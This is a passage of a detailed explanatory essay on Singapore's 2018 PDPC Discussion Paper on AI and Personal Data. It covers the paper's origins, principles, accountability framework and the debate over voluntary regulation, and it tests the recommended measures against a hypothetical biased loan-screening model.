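# Singapore's 2018 Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence and Personal Data

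## What the paper was and why it was published

The *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* is a 16-page policy paper published on 5 June 2018 by the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), Singapore's data protection regulator. It proposed a voluntary framework for companies that build AI or use it to make decisions affecting people. Its central idea was that these companies should be able to account for those decisions by showing a regulator or an affected person how they were made. In January 2019 the government adapted the paper into the first edition of the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, known as the Model Framework.

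### The regulator and its law

The PDPC dates from 2013, according to IMDA's *Personal Data Protection* page, and administers and enforces the *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* (PDPA). The Act governs how organisations collect, use and disclose personal data, which means data, whether true or not, about an individual who can be identified from it, either alone or combined with other information the organisation is likely to have. Under section 3, the Act's purpose is to recognise both the right of individuals to protect their data and the need of organisations to use it for purposes a reasonable person would find appropriate. The main obligations took effect in July 2014, just under four years before the discussion paper appeared, and do not bind government ministries or other public agencies.

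Section 5 of the PDPA designates the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) as the PDPC. IMDA also has the statutory task of promoting the competitiveness and development of Singapore's information, communications and media industry. In its *Accountability Agent APEC Recognition Renewal Application* (2024), a filing to a regional privacy scheme, IMDA acknowledged that the two are "the same legal entity" but described how their work is kept separate. The PDPC has its own staff, and only the Commissioner and the Commissioner's deputies and assistants can exercise the enforcement powers that IMDA has delegated to them. Privacy Laws & Business, a publisher on data protection law, classes the PDPC in its slides as a government authority and not an independent regulator.

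The separation that IMDA described matters most when the PDPC investigates or fines a company, and less when it publishes a policy paper. On AI policy, the two bodies worked more or less as one. IMDA wrote the fact sheet that accompanied the discussion paper, and IMDA's *Singapore Releases Asia's First Model AI Governance Framework* (2019) credited the paper jointly to the two bodies. The overlap continues under Denise Wong, who became Commissioner in April 2026 and also holds a senior IMDA post overseeing data and AI policy and the development of the industry around them, according to IMDA's *Ms Denise Wong Appointed as Commissioner of Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission* (2026).

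### The launch on 5 June 2018

S Iswaran, then Minister for Communications and Information, presented the paper at Innovfest Unbound, a technology festival that the National University of Singapore's enterprise arm ran with IMDA. He put attendance at over 12,000 people from more than 100 countries. PDPC's web notice, *Discussion Paper on AI and Personal Data Now Available* (2018), is dated 4 June, the day before the speech. The paper and the IMDA fact sheet are both dated 5 June, and the fact sheet was under embargo until the minister had spoken.

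*Speech by Mr S Iswaran, Minister for Communications and Information* (2018) dealt mostly with growing the digital economy through AI apprenticeships, data sharing between firms and research funding. Iswaran introduced the discussion paper as part of that programme. He argued that new technologies bring ethical problems along with their benefits, and that good regulation enables innovation by building public trust. Tan Kiat How, then the PDPC's Commissioner, made the same connection seven weeks later in *Keynote Speech by Commissioner of PDPC at the IAPP Asia Privacy Forum* (2018). He warned that if a data protection authority stays silent, the public may lack confidence in a new technology and be slow to adopt it. Companies worried about not knowing what regulators would expect of them, and the PDPC wrote in the paper that it wanted to give them "regulatory clarity".

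Consumer protection is a real aim of the paper, but the officials justified it mostly by its effect on adoption, reasoning that people who trust AI products will use them. One would expect this from an agency responsible for both protecting consumers and promoting adoption, and it explains much of the paper's tone.

IMDA's fact sheet, *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018), describes the paper as one of three connected initiatives. Another was an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, with V.K. Rajah, a former Attorney-General, as its first chairman. The Council was to advise the government on ethical questions and help it write voluntary standards and codes of practice for industry. IMDA meant the discussion paper to frame the Council's deliberations. It did not announce the full membership until 30 August, when *Composition of the Advisory Council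 on the Ethical Use of AI* (2018) listed eleven members, including representatives of Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, local business leaders and consumer advocates. The Council therefore started from a text that the PDPC had already written, and Tan's plan in July was for the Council and the PDPC to turn it into a model framework together.

The remaining initiative was a five-year research programme on the governance of AI and data use at the Singapore Management University School of Law. According to Singapore Management University's *SMU School of Law awarded significant research grant* (2018), the university won S$4.5 million for the programme from the National Research Foundation and IMDA in a competition open to all of Singapore's institutes of higher learning. The programme was to study legal and policy questions over a longer period than the Council's work allowed, and to supply the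 Council and the government with research.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, had collaborated on the paper from an early stage. Its committee on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency planned to use the paper in its discussions of AI in finance. In June 2018 the government was also reviewing the PDPA, which sets binding rules on personal data, in a separate process from the AI paper. Iswaran said in the same speech that the government might allow companies to use personal data after notifying people and giving them a period to opt out, or where the public benefit was significant.

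### Status and scope

The PDPC called the paper its "preliminary analysis" of some issues in the commercial development and adoption of AI. Its stated objective was to propose a framework for discussing ethical, governance and consumer protection issues in an orderly way. The PDPC hoped that the private sector would then develop voluntary codes of practice for single organisations, whole sectors or the entire digital economy. It invited companies to adapt the text for internal use and trade associations to adapt it for their members. The last page carries a notice that the contents are not "an authoritative statement of the law". The PDPC's web page for the paper gave an email address for feedback.

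Lawyers still read the paper for hints of possible future regulation. *Singapore mulls compliance framework for AI*, a Law.asia digest compiled with the law firm Baker McKenzie, said that there were no binding requirements so far but that the paper gave an insight into "potential regulatory touchpoints". The digest also refers to the framework's "obligations", which is too strong a word because the PDPC offered its measures as options that a company could adopt in full or in part.

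The PDPC stated its assumption that the framework is technology-neutral, so the same guidance applies whether a company uses hand-written rules or a neural network (a model that learns patterns from examples, and whose workings are often hard to explain). It also assumed that the framework is sector-agnostic, meaning that it sets a baseline for every industry and particular sectors can add stricter standards. The PDPC explicitly left open the question of who is legally liable when an AI system does damage, though it noted that the record-keeping it recommended would help preserve evidence for such disputes.

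### Who the framework was for

The PDPC divided the people and firms involved with AI into three groups. "AI Developers" make applications that use AI, such as off-the-shelf software, online services and mobile apps. They include manufacturers that build AI features into their devices and suppliers of AI components used in someone else's product. "User Companies" use AI in their operations. The paper's examples are a back office that processes loan applications, an e-commerce portal and a ride-hailing app. The term also covers a shop that sells smart home appliances, even if the shop uses no AI itself.

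The last group is consumers. The PDPC defined the other two groups but not this one, and it used "consumers", "customers" and "affected individuals" interchangeably. These are often the same people, but someone whose loan application fails never becomes the lender's customer, and a job applicant screened out by software was not applying to be a customer. "Affected individuals" describes these people better, and the PDPC used that term in the passages on explaining and reviewing decisions.

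The recommendations are for developers and User Companies. The PDPC expected the two groups to need different parts of the framework, but said that a company that only buys an AI product should still understand how developers train such systems. Otherwise the buyer may not realise that the training data contained a hidden bias, or that the model will need adjustment as conditions change.

### The two principles

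Two sets of principles had emerged from the PDPC's consultation. The first is that decisions made by AI, or with its help, should be explainable, transparent and fair.

The PDPC explained what it meant by these three words largely by asking questions. On explainability, it asked how a company could explain automated decisions, and the data behind them, to ordinary users in non-technical terms. Under transparency, it said that developers should be accountable for their algorithms and User Companies for the resulting decisions. It also said that companies should be able to tell consumers how and when AI plays a part in decisions about them. On fairness, it asked which practices would prevent unintentional discrimination, and suggested monitoring a system's decisions to detect it. It did not define fairness or choose a way to measure it, so two companies could both follow the principle and treat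 the same applicants differently.

The second principle is that AI systems, robots and decisions made using AI should be human-centric, which the PDPC explained as putting the individual customer or consumer "front and centre" of the design. Decisions should aim to benefit people or help them with a task, and companies should identify and communicate those benefits. Systems should not injure anyone. Decisions should not cause foreseeable harm to an individual or, where harm is necessary and "weighed against the greater good", should at least minimise it. This exception leaves companies a lot of room, because the PDPC did not say who should weigh the harm or how.

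A footnote broadens "harm" to include physical, psychological, emotional and economic harm, so a wrongly refused loan counts as well as a crushed hand. Loss of privacy is not listed, which is a little surprising in a paper by a privacy regulator, although the word "includes" leaves the list open. Most of the examples concern physical safety: a factory robot's arm that stops when a person steps into its working area, and self-driving cars with built-in speed limits. The exception is an insurer that automates travel insurance approvals to make its decisions more consistent.

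### The four stages

The framework puts the principles into practice in four stages:

1. A company identifies its objectives, which are to be able to explain its AI or at least verify that it works as intended, to handle data responsibly, and to communicate openly.
2. It selects organisational measures, such as internal oversight, risk assessments and records of how the system reaches decisions.
3. It plans its relations with consumers, including what to disclose, how to explain a decision and how people can ask for a review.
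4. It decides how much of a decision to leave to the machine, based on how probable and how severe the harm to a customer would be.

The order of the stages is slightly awkward. The PDPC says the assessment in the fourth stage affects how far a company needs to go in the second and third, so a company following the framework would probably want to do that assessment first.

### Who gave feedback

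The PDPC thanked 13 public bodies for their comments on the paper. They included the Monetary Authority, the Ministry of Health, the Land Transport Authority, the Attorney-General's Chambers, the Competition and Consumer Commission, and IMDA, the legal entity to which the PDPC belongs.

Nine others follow. Six are technology companies: Adobe, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Facebook, Microsoft and Symantec. Two are associations: BSA | The Software Alliance, which represents software makers, and AsiaDPO, a group for data protection officers. The only individual is Steven Tucker, a doctor and medical executive. The list includes no consumer association. It also includes no bank, insurer or retailer, although the PDPC had such businesses in mind when it wrote about User Companies. Public agencies may have represented some of these interests, but the private-sector comments came mostly from firms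 that sell technology, which had reason to welcome the "light-touch" governance that the paper favours. The acknowledgements do not show what any of them asked for, or whether the PDPC changed anything in response.

### How much of it is about personal data

Despite its title, the Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence and Personal Data contains very little about personal data. Outside names and headings, the phrase occurs five times in 16 pages. Two of these are in the introduction, two are in a footnote on "data protection by design" (building safeguards into a system from the start), and one is in a passage about telling people how a company has matched their data to a marketing profile. The paper mentions the Personal Data Protection Act by name once. The Personal Data Protection Commission argued briefly that because Singapore has a services economy, AI there will probably process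 personal data, so a framework for AI is "also relevant" to protecting that data.

The paper has plenty on data in general, such as where a dataset came from, how recent it is and whether it is biased, but those questions apply equally to non-personal data such as factory sensor readings. It does not answer whether a company could lawfully train a model on its customers' records. The PDPC addressed that later in its *Advisory Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in AI*, which set out when the PDPA's exceptions for business improvement and research cover the development of an AI system, with personalised product recommendations as one example. Further guidelines, on generative AI, followed in 2026. They cover collecting personal data from websites and reusing data that customers gave for other purposes, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative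 AI Development* (2026) explains.

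## What accountability means in the paper, and the case for a voluntary framework

The PDPC called its proposal "accountability-based" but never formally defined accountability. It came closest in the second stage of the framework, where it described its recommended measures as practices that help organisations "render an account" of how decisions are made. The account is for a regulator, an affected individual or an interested stakeholder. The PDPC did not explain who counts as an interested stakeholder, though a business partner presumably would.

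To be accountable in the PDPC's sense, a company that screens job applicants with software must be able to give both regulators and applicants answers it can back up. A regulator might ask for test results and a record of which version of the model was running on a given day. A rejected applicant is more likely to ask what counted against them and whether a person will review the application. The company therefore has to start keeping the evidence before anyone asks for it.

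### Where the idea came from

The idea is much older than the debate about AI. In 1980 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted privacy guidelines with eight basic principles, such as limits on collecting personal data and on reusing it for new purposes. Under the accountability principle, whoever decides how the data is used must answer for complying with the other seven. When the OECD (2013) revised the guidelines, it added that an organisation should have a privacy programme suited to the scale and sensitivity of its operations, with risk assessments, internal oversight and plans for handling inquiries and incidents. The organisation should also be ready to demonstrate the programme, particularly if a privacy regulator asks. In later guidance, the OECD (2023) found a consensus that accountability means taking responsibility for the use of personal data and being able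 to demonstrate this to others.

The discussion paper's measures follow the same pattern of oversight, risk assessment, review and records. But under the OECD principle, an organisation accounts for something fairly definite, such as whether it told people why it was collecting their data by the time it collected it. Under the discussion paper, a company would account for how it makes decisions, and one of the standards for judging those decisions is fairness, which the PDPC left undefined. A company could give a complete account and still leave a regulator unsure whether it had met that standard.

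Singapore's data protection law also contains accountability duties. Section 11 of the PDPA requires an organisation to appoint at least one person to be responsible for its compliance, although the legal responsibility stays with the organisation. Section 12 requires policies and practices for meeting the Act's obligations, and a process for handling complaints. Under section 4(3), an organisation that hires a contractor to process data has the same obligations as if it had processed the data itself. PDPC's *Advisory Guidelines on Key Concepts in the PDPA* (2017) calls the duties to have and publicise policies the "Openness Obligation". According to the guidelines, individuals can complain to the PDPC or sue for losses when an organisation breaks the Act, and the PDPC can impose a penalty of up to S$1 million.

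From about 2017 the PDPC tried to get companies to think beyond these minimum duties. Its Commissioner, Tan Kiat How, called this a "pivot from compliance to accountability". Tan (2018), in *Speech by PDPC Commissioner Tan Kiat How at the Data Protection Seminar*, argued that obeying the law was still necessary but no longer enough, and that companies should identify and deal with risks in advance. Tan (2019), in *Keynote Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Commissioner of PDPC*, described the pivot as a change of emphasis rather than principle. He thought a box-checking approach was impractical when technology kept changing and could stop businesses from making good use of data.

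The PDPC supported the campaign with a self-assessment tool, a guide to assessing the impact of data projects, and a certificate called the Data Protection Trustmark. IMDA and PDPC (2018) opened the Trustmark pilot with eight organisations, including DBS Bank and Singtel, seven weeks after the discussion paper came out. Companies that pass an independent assessment of their practices can display the logo for three years. PDPC's *New Accountability Guide Now Available* (2019) records that the Openness Obligation became the "Accountability Obligation" in July 2019.

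The PDPC also changed how it enforced the Act. Tan said that a company with a good plan for handling data breaches could offer to carry it out and, if it did so effectively, avoid a long investigation. This gave companies a reason to prepare. The discussion paper used the campaign's vocabulary but offered companies no certificate or gentler enforcement, since there were no AI rules to enforce.

### Accountability, liability, compliance, transparency and fairness

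Accountability is distinct from legal liability, which the PDPC left unresolved. A court would have to decide under the general law who pays when an AI system causes damage. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) point out in *Governing intelligence* that Singapore has no product liability statute, so a claimant would rely on contract, negligence and other torts, or laws such as the Sale of Goods Act. The records the PDPC recommended could be evidence for either side, so a company that expects to lose such a case has some reason not to keep them.

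Accountability also does not replace compliance with the PDPA. *Accountability* (2011), a compendium by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, states that accountable organisations must still obey existing law. A company that trained a model on customer data it had no right to use would still be in breach, even if it had kept immaculate records of the training, and those records would make the breach easier to prove.

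The line between accountability and transparency is less clear, because the PDPC explained transparency partly in terms of who should be accountable for what. But a company can tell consumers that it uses AI without being able to reconstruct any particular decision, or keep excellent records while telling the public very little. As an example of the latter, the PDPC suggested that where harm to customers is both likely and severe, a company might have an employee make the final decision and concentrate on making its system consistent and traceable. The company might then see no need to tell customers much about its internal processes. It is strange to tell so little to the customers who have the most at stake.

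The gap between accountability and fairness matters most. Suppose the recruiter's software marks applicants down for career breaks, and so rejects more women than men. The process is unfair even if the company knows where every piece of training data came from and can explain every score.

The PDPC saw the problem and told User Companies to distinguish "data accountability" from their responsibility to avoid "discriminatory, unfair or unlawful decisions". Data accountability meant making sure that data is complete and comprehensive during data preparation and model building. Yet in the sentence before, the PDPC promised too much when it wrote that good data accountability practices reassure consumers that decisions "do not risk unintentional discrimination". Good data practices can reduce the risk, but the recruiter's records might be accurate and complete because they capture every career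 break.

### The argument for a light touch

The PDPC did not set out its case for a voluntary framework as a formal argument. The following is a reconstruction from the paper:

1. Detailed rules imposed too early could hinder or distort the development of AI. The PDPC states this directly.
2. Companies can fit measures to their own systems. The PDPC says that they may select and customise its options, but the further claim that they will do this better than a regulator could is reconstruction.
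3. Companies will act without compulsion because they want consumers to trust them. The PDPC says that its measures build trust, but not that trust is a strong enough motive by itself.
4. Voluntary codes can then spread through each sector. The PDPC presents this as a hope.

The warning about early rules has held up fairly well. The government has since written separate frameworks for generative AI, which produces text and images, and for agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. Detailed rules written in 2018 would probably have needed rewriting for both. But this is an argument against prescriptive rules, and binding rules don't have to be prescriptive. The PDPA requires a "reasonable effort" to ensure that personal data is accurate, as the PDPC explained in its 2017 guidelines. A law could similarly require companies to give people reasons for important automated decisions,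 and let the companies choose how to do it.

The PDPC also did not say when rules would stop being premature. *How to address the AI Governance discussion?* (Remolina and Seah, 2019), a speech written for the head of the government-funded AI governance centre at Singapore Management University, called the technology "too new and too nascent" for firm rules. At Davos in 2025, the deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, was still defending a "very light touch", according to Manoj Harjani's essay *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* in Issues in Science and Technology. If the novelty of AI is a reason to wait, the wait may never end, because the field keeps producing new kinds of system.

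A company usually knows its own business better than a regulator does. A measure that suits a chatbot may be useless for a factory robot. The OECD also wants organisations to tailor their privacy programmes, but it expects them to show the result to a regulator on request. Under the discussion paper, a company could choose its own measures and its own idea of fairness, and nobody would check either choice. Companies that buy AI may also know less about it than the argument for a voluntary framework requires. One firm may buy a model from a second and train it further on data from a third, so none of them fully knows how the system was made.

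The PDPC had survey evidence on data protection for the claim about consumer trust. IMDA and PDPC reported a survey of 1,500 people in early 2018 in which two-thirds favoured organisations with sound data protection. Tan added that four in five would be more willing to share data with companies holding the Trustmark. These figures are self-reported, and people often say they care about privacy more than their behaviour suggests. They also concern a certificate that customers can see. The discussion paper offered nothing like it for AI, so a customer would have struggled to tell a careful company from a careless one. Trust also gives a recruiter only a weak reason to treat rejected applicants well, because they do not pay for its services.

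Finance gives some support to the hope that codes would spread by sector. By June 2019 the Monetary Authority had published its own principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for financial firms. But the Monetary Authority regulates those firms, so they have good reason to listen even to its advice. A trade association writing a code for retailers has no comparable power over its members.

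### The Non-Profit Working Group's response

The most detailed of these criticisms came from the Non-Profit Working Group on AI, whose members included AI researchers, data scientists, academics and people from the charities DataKind SG and Effective Altruism SG. Its *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (26 June 2019) addressed the Model Framework, not the discussion paper, but the objections below apply to both because the Model Framework kept the voluntary design. The group agreed that companies needed baseline guidance and spent three months preparing suggestions for improving the framework.

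Its economic objection was that the recommended measures take time and money, so a company that adopts them may lose ground to rivals that don't. This could happen even if the measures are good for business overall. In a hypothetical industry of ten similar firms, each can spend S$100,000 on testing and explaining its systems. Each firm that does so increases public trust in AI, which raises the industry's profit by S$300,000 before that cost. If customers can't tell the firms apart, the extra profit is spread evenly, and a firm gets back only S$30,000 from its own spending. Each firm would gain S$200,000 if all ten paid, but any one of them would be S$70,000 better off not paying, whatever the others did.

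This is a serious problem for the PDPC's argument because officials mainly wanted to increase trust in AI as a whole, and every company shares that benefit whether or not it has contributed. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI suggested that the PDPC hold meetings where companies could show each other that they were able and willing to follow the framework. That might reassure firms that expect their rivals to cheat, but it would not remove their own temptation to cheat. A certificate like the Trustmark might do more, since a careful firm would keep more of the reward.

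The group also objected that the consultation leaned towards industry. The Model Framework's acknowledgements listed only corporations and trade organisations, and the group asked the PDPC to seek out academics and civil society, perhaps through citizen juries. However, the minister wrote in the foreword that academics had taken part, and the Advisory Council included consumer advocates, so the process involved a broader range of people than the acknowledgements listed. The discussion paper's private contributors also leaned towards industry, though that does not prove their advice was bad.

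The group argued that no set of internal procedures can guarantee fairness, even when the data has no statistical bias. For example, a designer might assume that everyone in Singapore speaks English, Malay, Mandarin or Tamil. The system would then fail people who speak none of these languages, and checking the data might never reveal the problem. The group recommended that staff keep questioning their assumptions beyond what the framework requires. This is sensible advice, but a voluntary framework can't make companies follow it.

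### Wider criticism and evidence of adoption

Academic critics have made similar points about voluntary AI codes in general. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) accepts that such codes can improve a company's culture, but finds little accountability or transparency in their enforcement. It recommends combining them with mandatory rules. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that Singapore's Model Framework relies largely on companies choosing to follow it. The framework sets no penalties of its own and gives people harmed by an AI system no general right of redress. Allen and colleagues are more sympathetic to the approach, but think it is too early to tell whether it will succeed.

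Some companies adopted the practices. Remolina and Seah describe UCARE.AI, which estimates hospital bills for four large hospitals in Singapore and regularly checks its predictions against actual results. Civil Service College's *Governing AI* mentions that the PDPC later published a compendium of such cases. These examples show that the measures are workable, but they are a poor guide to how many companies use the framework, because a company that ignored it would not volunteer as a case study.

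### Replies to the critics

Defenders of the voluntary approach can point out that Singapore also has a binding law, the PDPA. Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure* cites the PDPC's enforcement record, including penalties totalling S$1 million over the SingHealth case, in which hackers accessed the records of 1.5 million patients. That was a failure to keep data secure, which the PDPA directly covers. But a company that collects data lawfully, guards it well and then uses it to make unfair decisions may not break the Act. The PDPA lets people ask how an organisation has used their data over the past year, but it doesn't give them a right to know why a decision went against them.

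Sector laws fill some of the gaps. Allen and colleagues cite the Road Traffic Act and the Health Products Act as examples of statutes that cover particular aspects of AI. Relying on such laws works well for self-driving cars and medical devices, but less well for online shops or recruiters.

A further reply is that the government can revise guidance much faster than a statute. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the government launched its framework for agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it in May and June. These revisions keep the guidance current, but they give a reluctant company no new reason to follow it.

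The possibility of legislation might persuade companies to follow voluntary guidance. Allen and colleagues emphasise that Singapore's government can impose legal rules quickly when it thinks them necessary, which makes it less risky to begin with voluntary ones. Companies had reason to take the possibility seriously in 2018, when a Baker McKenzie note published by Conventus Law (2018) predicted that the industry's response would determine how the PDPC's light-touch view developed. But for this to work, the government has to find out when companies are ignoring the guidance, and the discussion paper did not ask them to report anything. As a partial solution, the Non-Profit Working Group on AI proposed in 2019 that the PDPC could collect samples of data and decisions from companies and check them against the principles.

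## What companies were asked to do, tested on a lending example

The Non-Profit Working Group on AI wanted the PDPC to check samples of companies' decisions, which would work only if the companies had kept the right records. A hypothetical lender helps show which records the PDPC's measures would produce and what they would miss. The lender buys a neural network to screen 10,000 loan applications a year, half from each of two groups. The network refuses 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 would have defaulted. It refuses the other 400 wrongly, because they would have repaid.

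| | Applications | Wrongly refused | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| Group B | 5,000 | 300 | 6% |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |

An applicant from group B is three times as likely as one from group A to be refused a loan they would have repaid, but a manager who sees only the bottom row cannot know this.

### Explaining, verifying, repeating and tracing

As an objective of the framework, explainability means that a company can explain how its AI system works. Explaining a particular decision is a separate matter, which the PDPC covered later, among the measures for consumers. The lender might accurately describe how neural networks learn and still be unable to tell an applicant why it turned her down.

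If a company may be unable to explain a system, such as a neural network, the PDPC accepted verifiability instead. The company should at least be able to check that the system performs as expected and "within the technical and ethical parameters set". A footnote suggests using methods from ordinary software engineering, such as testing, monitoring the system while it runs and mathematical proof, usually with some human oversight.

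This is a sensible fallback, because Group B would gain more from an accurate count of wrong refusals than from an explanation of how neural networks work. But the result of the check depends on parameters that the company sets itself. The network passes if the lender limits wrong refusals to 5% overall, but fails if the lender applies the same limit to each group separately.

The lender would also struggle to get the count, because it can see which borrowers default but not which refused applicants would have repaid. It could approve a random 100 of the 1,000 refused applicants as a test. About 40 would repay, which would reveal the scale of the problem, but about 60 would default, and the lender would need a larger sample to compare the groups reliably. The PDPC mentioned both false positives and false negatives in its discussion of data, but not that a company may be able to see only one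 of them.

Repeatability means the system acts or decides consistently in the same scenario. The PDPC suggested that companies test for this in live use, plan how to handle decisions that can't be repeated, and account for changes in models that evolve over time. The lender's network could pass every such test even if it refused the same 300 people in group B each time they applied.

Traceability concerns how the system arrives at its decisions or suggestions. The PDPC recommended an audit trail and a "black box recorder" that captures all incoming data. It also recommended that the company store this data unaltered for as long as is usual in its industry. The lender could then show what it knew about an applicant on the day, which version of the network was running and what score it gave, but it still might not know why. Even a complete log would not show the gap between the groups unless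 somebody also recorded each applicant's group and compared the results.

### Data and internal controls

The PDPC wanted companies to understand the lineage of their data, meaning where it came from, how people collected, curated and moved it, and how the company keeps it accurate. A provenance record documents this history, including which data went into a model. The lender could use one to trace a series of bad refusals to, say, a batch of outdated income figures. But the lender bought its network, so the developer holds the most useful records, and the lender would need to ask for them before signing the contract.

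A veracity score rates how much problems such as contradictions or stale entries affect a dataset. Developers could score their training data, and User Companies could score the data they feed in, such as the lender's application forms. The PDPC gave no scale or formula. It also used "veracity" in two senses, for the risk of hidden bias in one place and for false or inaccurate data in another. Suppose loan officers used to approve very few people from group B, so the training data contains few examples of them repaying. The data could score well for accuracy because every entry is correct, but the network would have little evidence about who in group B is likely to repay.

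The PDPC asked companies to adopt practices for detecting bias but didn't name a test. The obvious test is to compare error rates between groups, which requires the lender to know which group each applicant belongs to. To find out, it may have to collect sensitive personal data that it otherwise wouldn't. The paper doesn't discuss this trade-off, which is a real omission given its subject.

The PDPC suggested that a company make its departments aware of their responsibilities, review exceptions, and send reports to people senior enough to act on them. In a risk assessment, the company would consider the expected and worst-case effects of each candidate model, and it would document its reasons for choosing one. It would then review its reliance on AI periodically and whenever something important changed, such as the model.

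Models also need tuning, since a network trained on loans made in a boom may predict repayment poorly in a recession. But the lender's new data includes repayments only from people it approved, so tuning the network on that data may preserve its mistakes about group B.

The PDPC left open whether every company should have its algorithm audited. It told companies to consider the expertise required, the supplier's trade secrets and how useful the results would be. The lender could test the network without seeing any trade secrets by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's group and comparing the answers. This would detect direct use of group membership, but not a network that infers it from something like an address.

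The PDPC made some of these recommendations more firmly than others. It wrote that AI models "must" operate on accurate information, but only that organisations "should consider" generating the records that would help the models do so.

### Measures for applicants

The PDPC used "should consider" for all five of its main consumer measures:

- **Disclosure:** telling people that the company uses AI, whether the AI makes the decision or only assists.
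- **Explanation:** describing in advance how the company uses AI, or giving reasons for a specific decision "where appropriate or available".
- **Opting out:** letting people avoid a fully automated process. The PDPC warned that this could be inefficient, technically infeasible or uncompetitive, but thought it could be worthwhile where the impact on a person is significant.
- **Feedback:** providing a channel, such as an email address, for questions and for correcting inaccurate data.
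- **Review:** letting people ask the company to look at a decision again. The PDPC said this "could be reasonable" when the decision was fully automated.

These measures depend on each other. Applicants who don't know about the network won't know to opt out of it, and those who aren't given reasons for a decision will find it hard to argue for a review.

They also work one person at a time. Each of the 300 people wrongly refused in group B sees only their own refusal, which looks the same as a correct one. Suppose that a tenth of the wrongly refused applicants in each group ask for a review and that every review succeeds. The lender then corrects 40 of its 400 errors. The error rates fall to 1.8% for group A and 5.4% for group B, so group B's rate is still three times as high.

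Under disclosure, the PDPC added that companies should consider carrying out ethical evaluations and giving customers "meaningful summaries" of them. This is the measure most likely to expose the gap, since outsiders could see it if the lender's summary included error rates by group. But the lender would choose what to include, and it has an obvious reason to publish only the 4%.

### Three degrees of human involvement

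For the last stage of the framework, the PDPC described three approaches:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** the system suggests one or more options, and a person "ultimately makes the final decision". The example is an employee who receives options customised for the case he is handling.
- **Human-over-the-loop:** a person has already made a choice and relies on the system to suggest how to carry it out. The example is someone who enters a destination into a navigation system, which suggests routes.
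- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the system decides automatically, based on a predetermined set of scenarios, so the company has to plan for exceptions. The example is a cleaning robot that maps its own path while avoiding "no-go zones" set by people.

The lender has a human in the loop if an employee reads the network's recommendation and then decides, and a human out of the loop if the network refuses applicants by itself. Human-over-the-loop is harder to apply. An employee could approve a loan and let the system suggest repayment plans, but that example doesn't cover the decision whether to lend. The navigation example is also confusing, because a driver choosing between suggested routes looks a lot like an employee choosing between suggested options.

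In a footnote, the PDPC says it adapted the approaches from *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014), a law review article on credit scores and similar ratings. Citron and Pasquale had taken their categories from a Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons. Their middle category is human-*on*-the-loop, in which a weapon selects targets and fires by itself while a human operator watches and can override it. The PDPC changed the preposition and, more importantly, removed the supervision, since the person in its navigation example picks a destination but does not oversee anything. By 2020 the PDPC had put supervision back. *Responsible AI made easy for organisations* (PDPC, 2020) keeps the navigation example but describes a user who can take over when the AI meets something unexpected.

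The two documents also differ on who should check scoring systems. Citron and Pasquale wanted the US Federal Trade Commission to test credit-scoring systems for bias, with access to the datasets, the source code and the programmers' notes. They proposed licences and audits for scoring in areas such as employment and insurance, and wrote that companies can't be relied on to regulate themselves because their task is to find the most efficient method, not to protect values such as fairness. They also suggested letting people see how their score would change if, say, they left a bill unpaid for another month. The PDPC shared their interest in audit trails and in letting people challenge decisions, but it made these voluntary and did not include testing by a regulator.

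### The harm matrix

The PDPC proposed that companies choose among the three approaches using a matrix of the probability and severity of harm to the customer. The text discusses only the case where both are high, and suggests a human in the loop for it. A footnote adds that companies can also put a human in the loop for low-risk decisions.

It is useful to consider severity separately from probability, because an average can hide a small chance of disaster. But the PDPC set no threshold for "high" probability or severity, so the lender could defend almost any answer. The chance of a wrongful refusal is 4% for each applicant, which sounds low, but it is 6% for applicants in group B, and the chance that the lender will wrongly refuse at least one person this year is practically 100%. Severity is just as flexible, because losing a loan for a new phone is a nuisance, while losing one that would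 have kept a business open could be ruinous.

The matrix is less helpful with hard cases than with easy ones, which don't need a threshold. Few people would disagree with IMDA's worked example about online product recommendations, in which it said no human needed to be involved. The probability of a poor recommendation might be high or low, but the severity was low because customers could decline to buy.

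**Rare but severe harm.** Suppose the network wrongly marks one applicant in 10,000 as a fraudster, and other lenders then refuse that person too. An employee who spent ten minutes checking each application would need about 1,670 hours, close to a year's work, to find one mistake, and most people's attention would wander long before then. It would be more sensible to let the network handle ordinary applications and have a person review every suspected fraud. The PDPC's advice on exceptions suggests something similar, but the matrix is meant for choosing a single approach, and this solution combines two.

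Before it has run any tests, the lender doesn't know its error rates, so it doesn't know how probable harm is. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI later observed that harms from AI can be counterintuitive, and that even the most experienced companies have found them difficult to anticipate. A careful lender would treat an unknown probability as high until it had evidence, but nothing in the PDPC's text prevents a careless one from calling it low because nobody has complained.

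**A system that makes no decision.** Suppose the lender adds a chatbot, and it wrongly tells a self-employed woman that she isn't eligible for a loan, so she never applies. This harms her, but there is no decision for a person to make, supervise or review, and her case doesn't appear in the lender's table. The PDPC discussed chatbots only to ask whether companies should tell customers that they are not talking to a human. This narrow focus was understandable in 2018, but it weakens the claim that the framework is technology-neutral. The PDPC's 2024 guidelines on recommendation and decision systems leave out text generators, according to Data Protection Report's *Singapore releases new guidelines on the use of personal data in AI systems* (2024).

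### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

The PDPC let a company tell customers less if a person made the decision, because the decision was then not automated. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the PDPC's own advice to consider disclosing AI that only assists. It also assumes that the person influences the decision enough for applicants to worry less about the AI.

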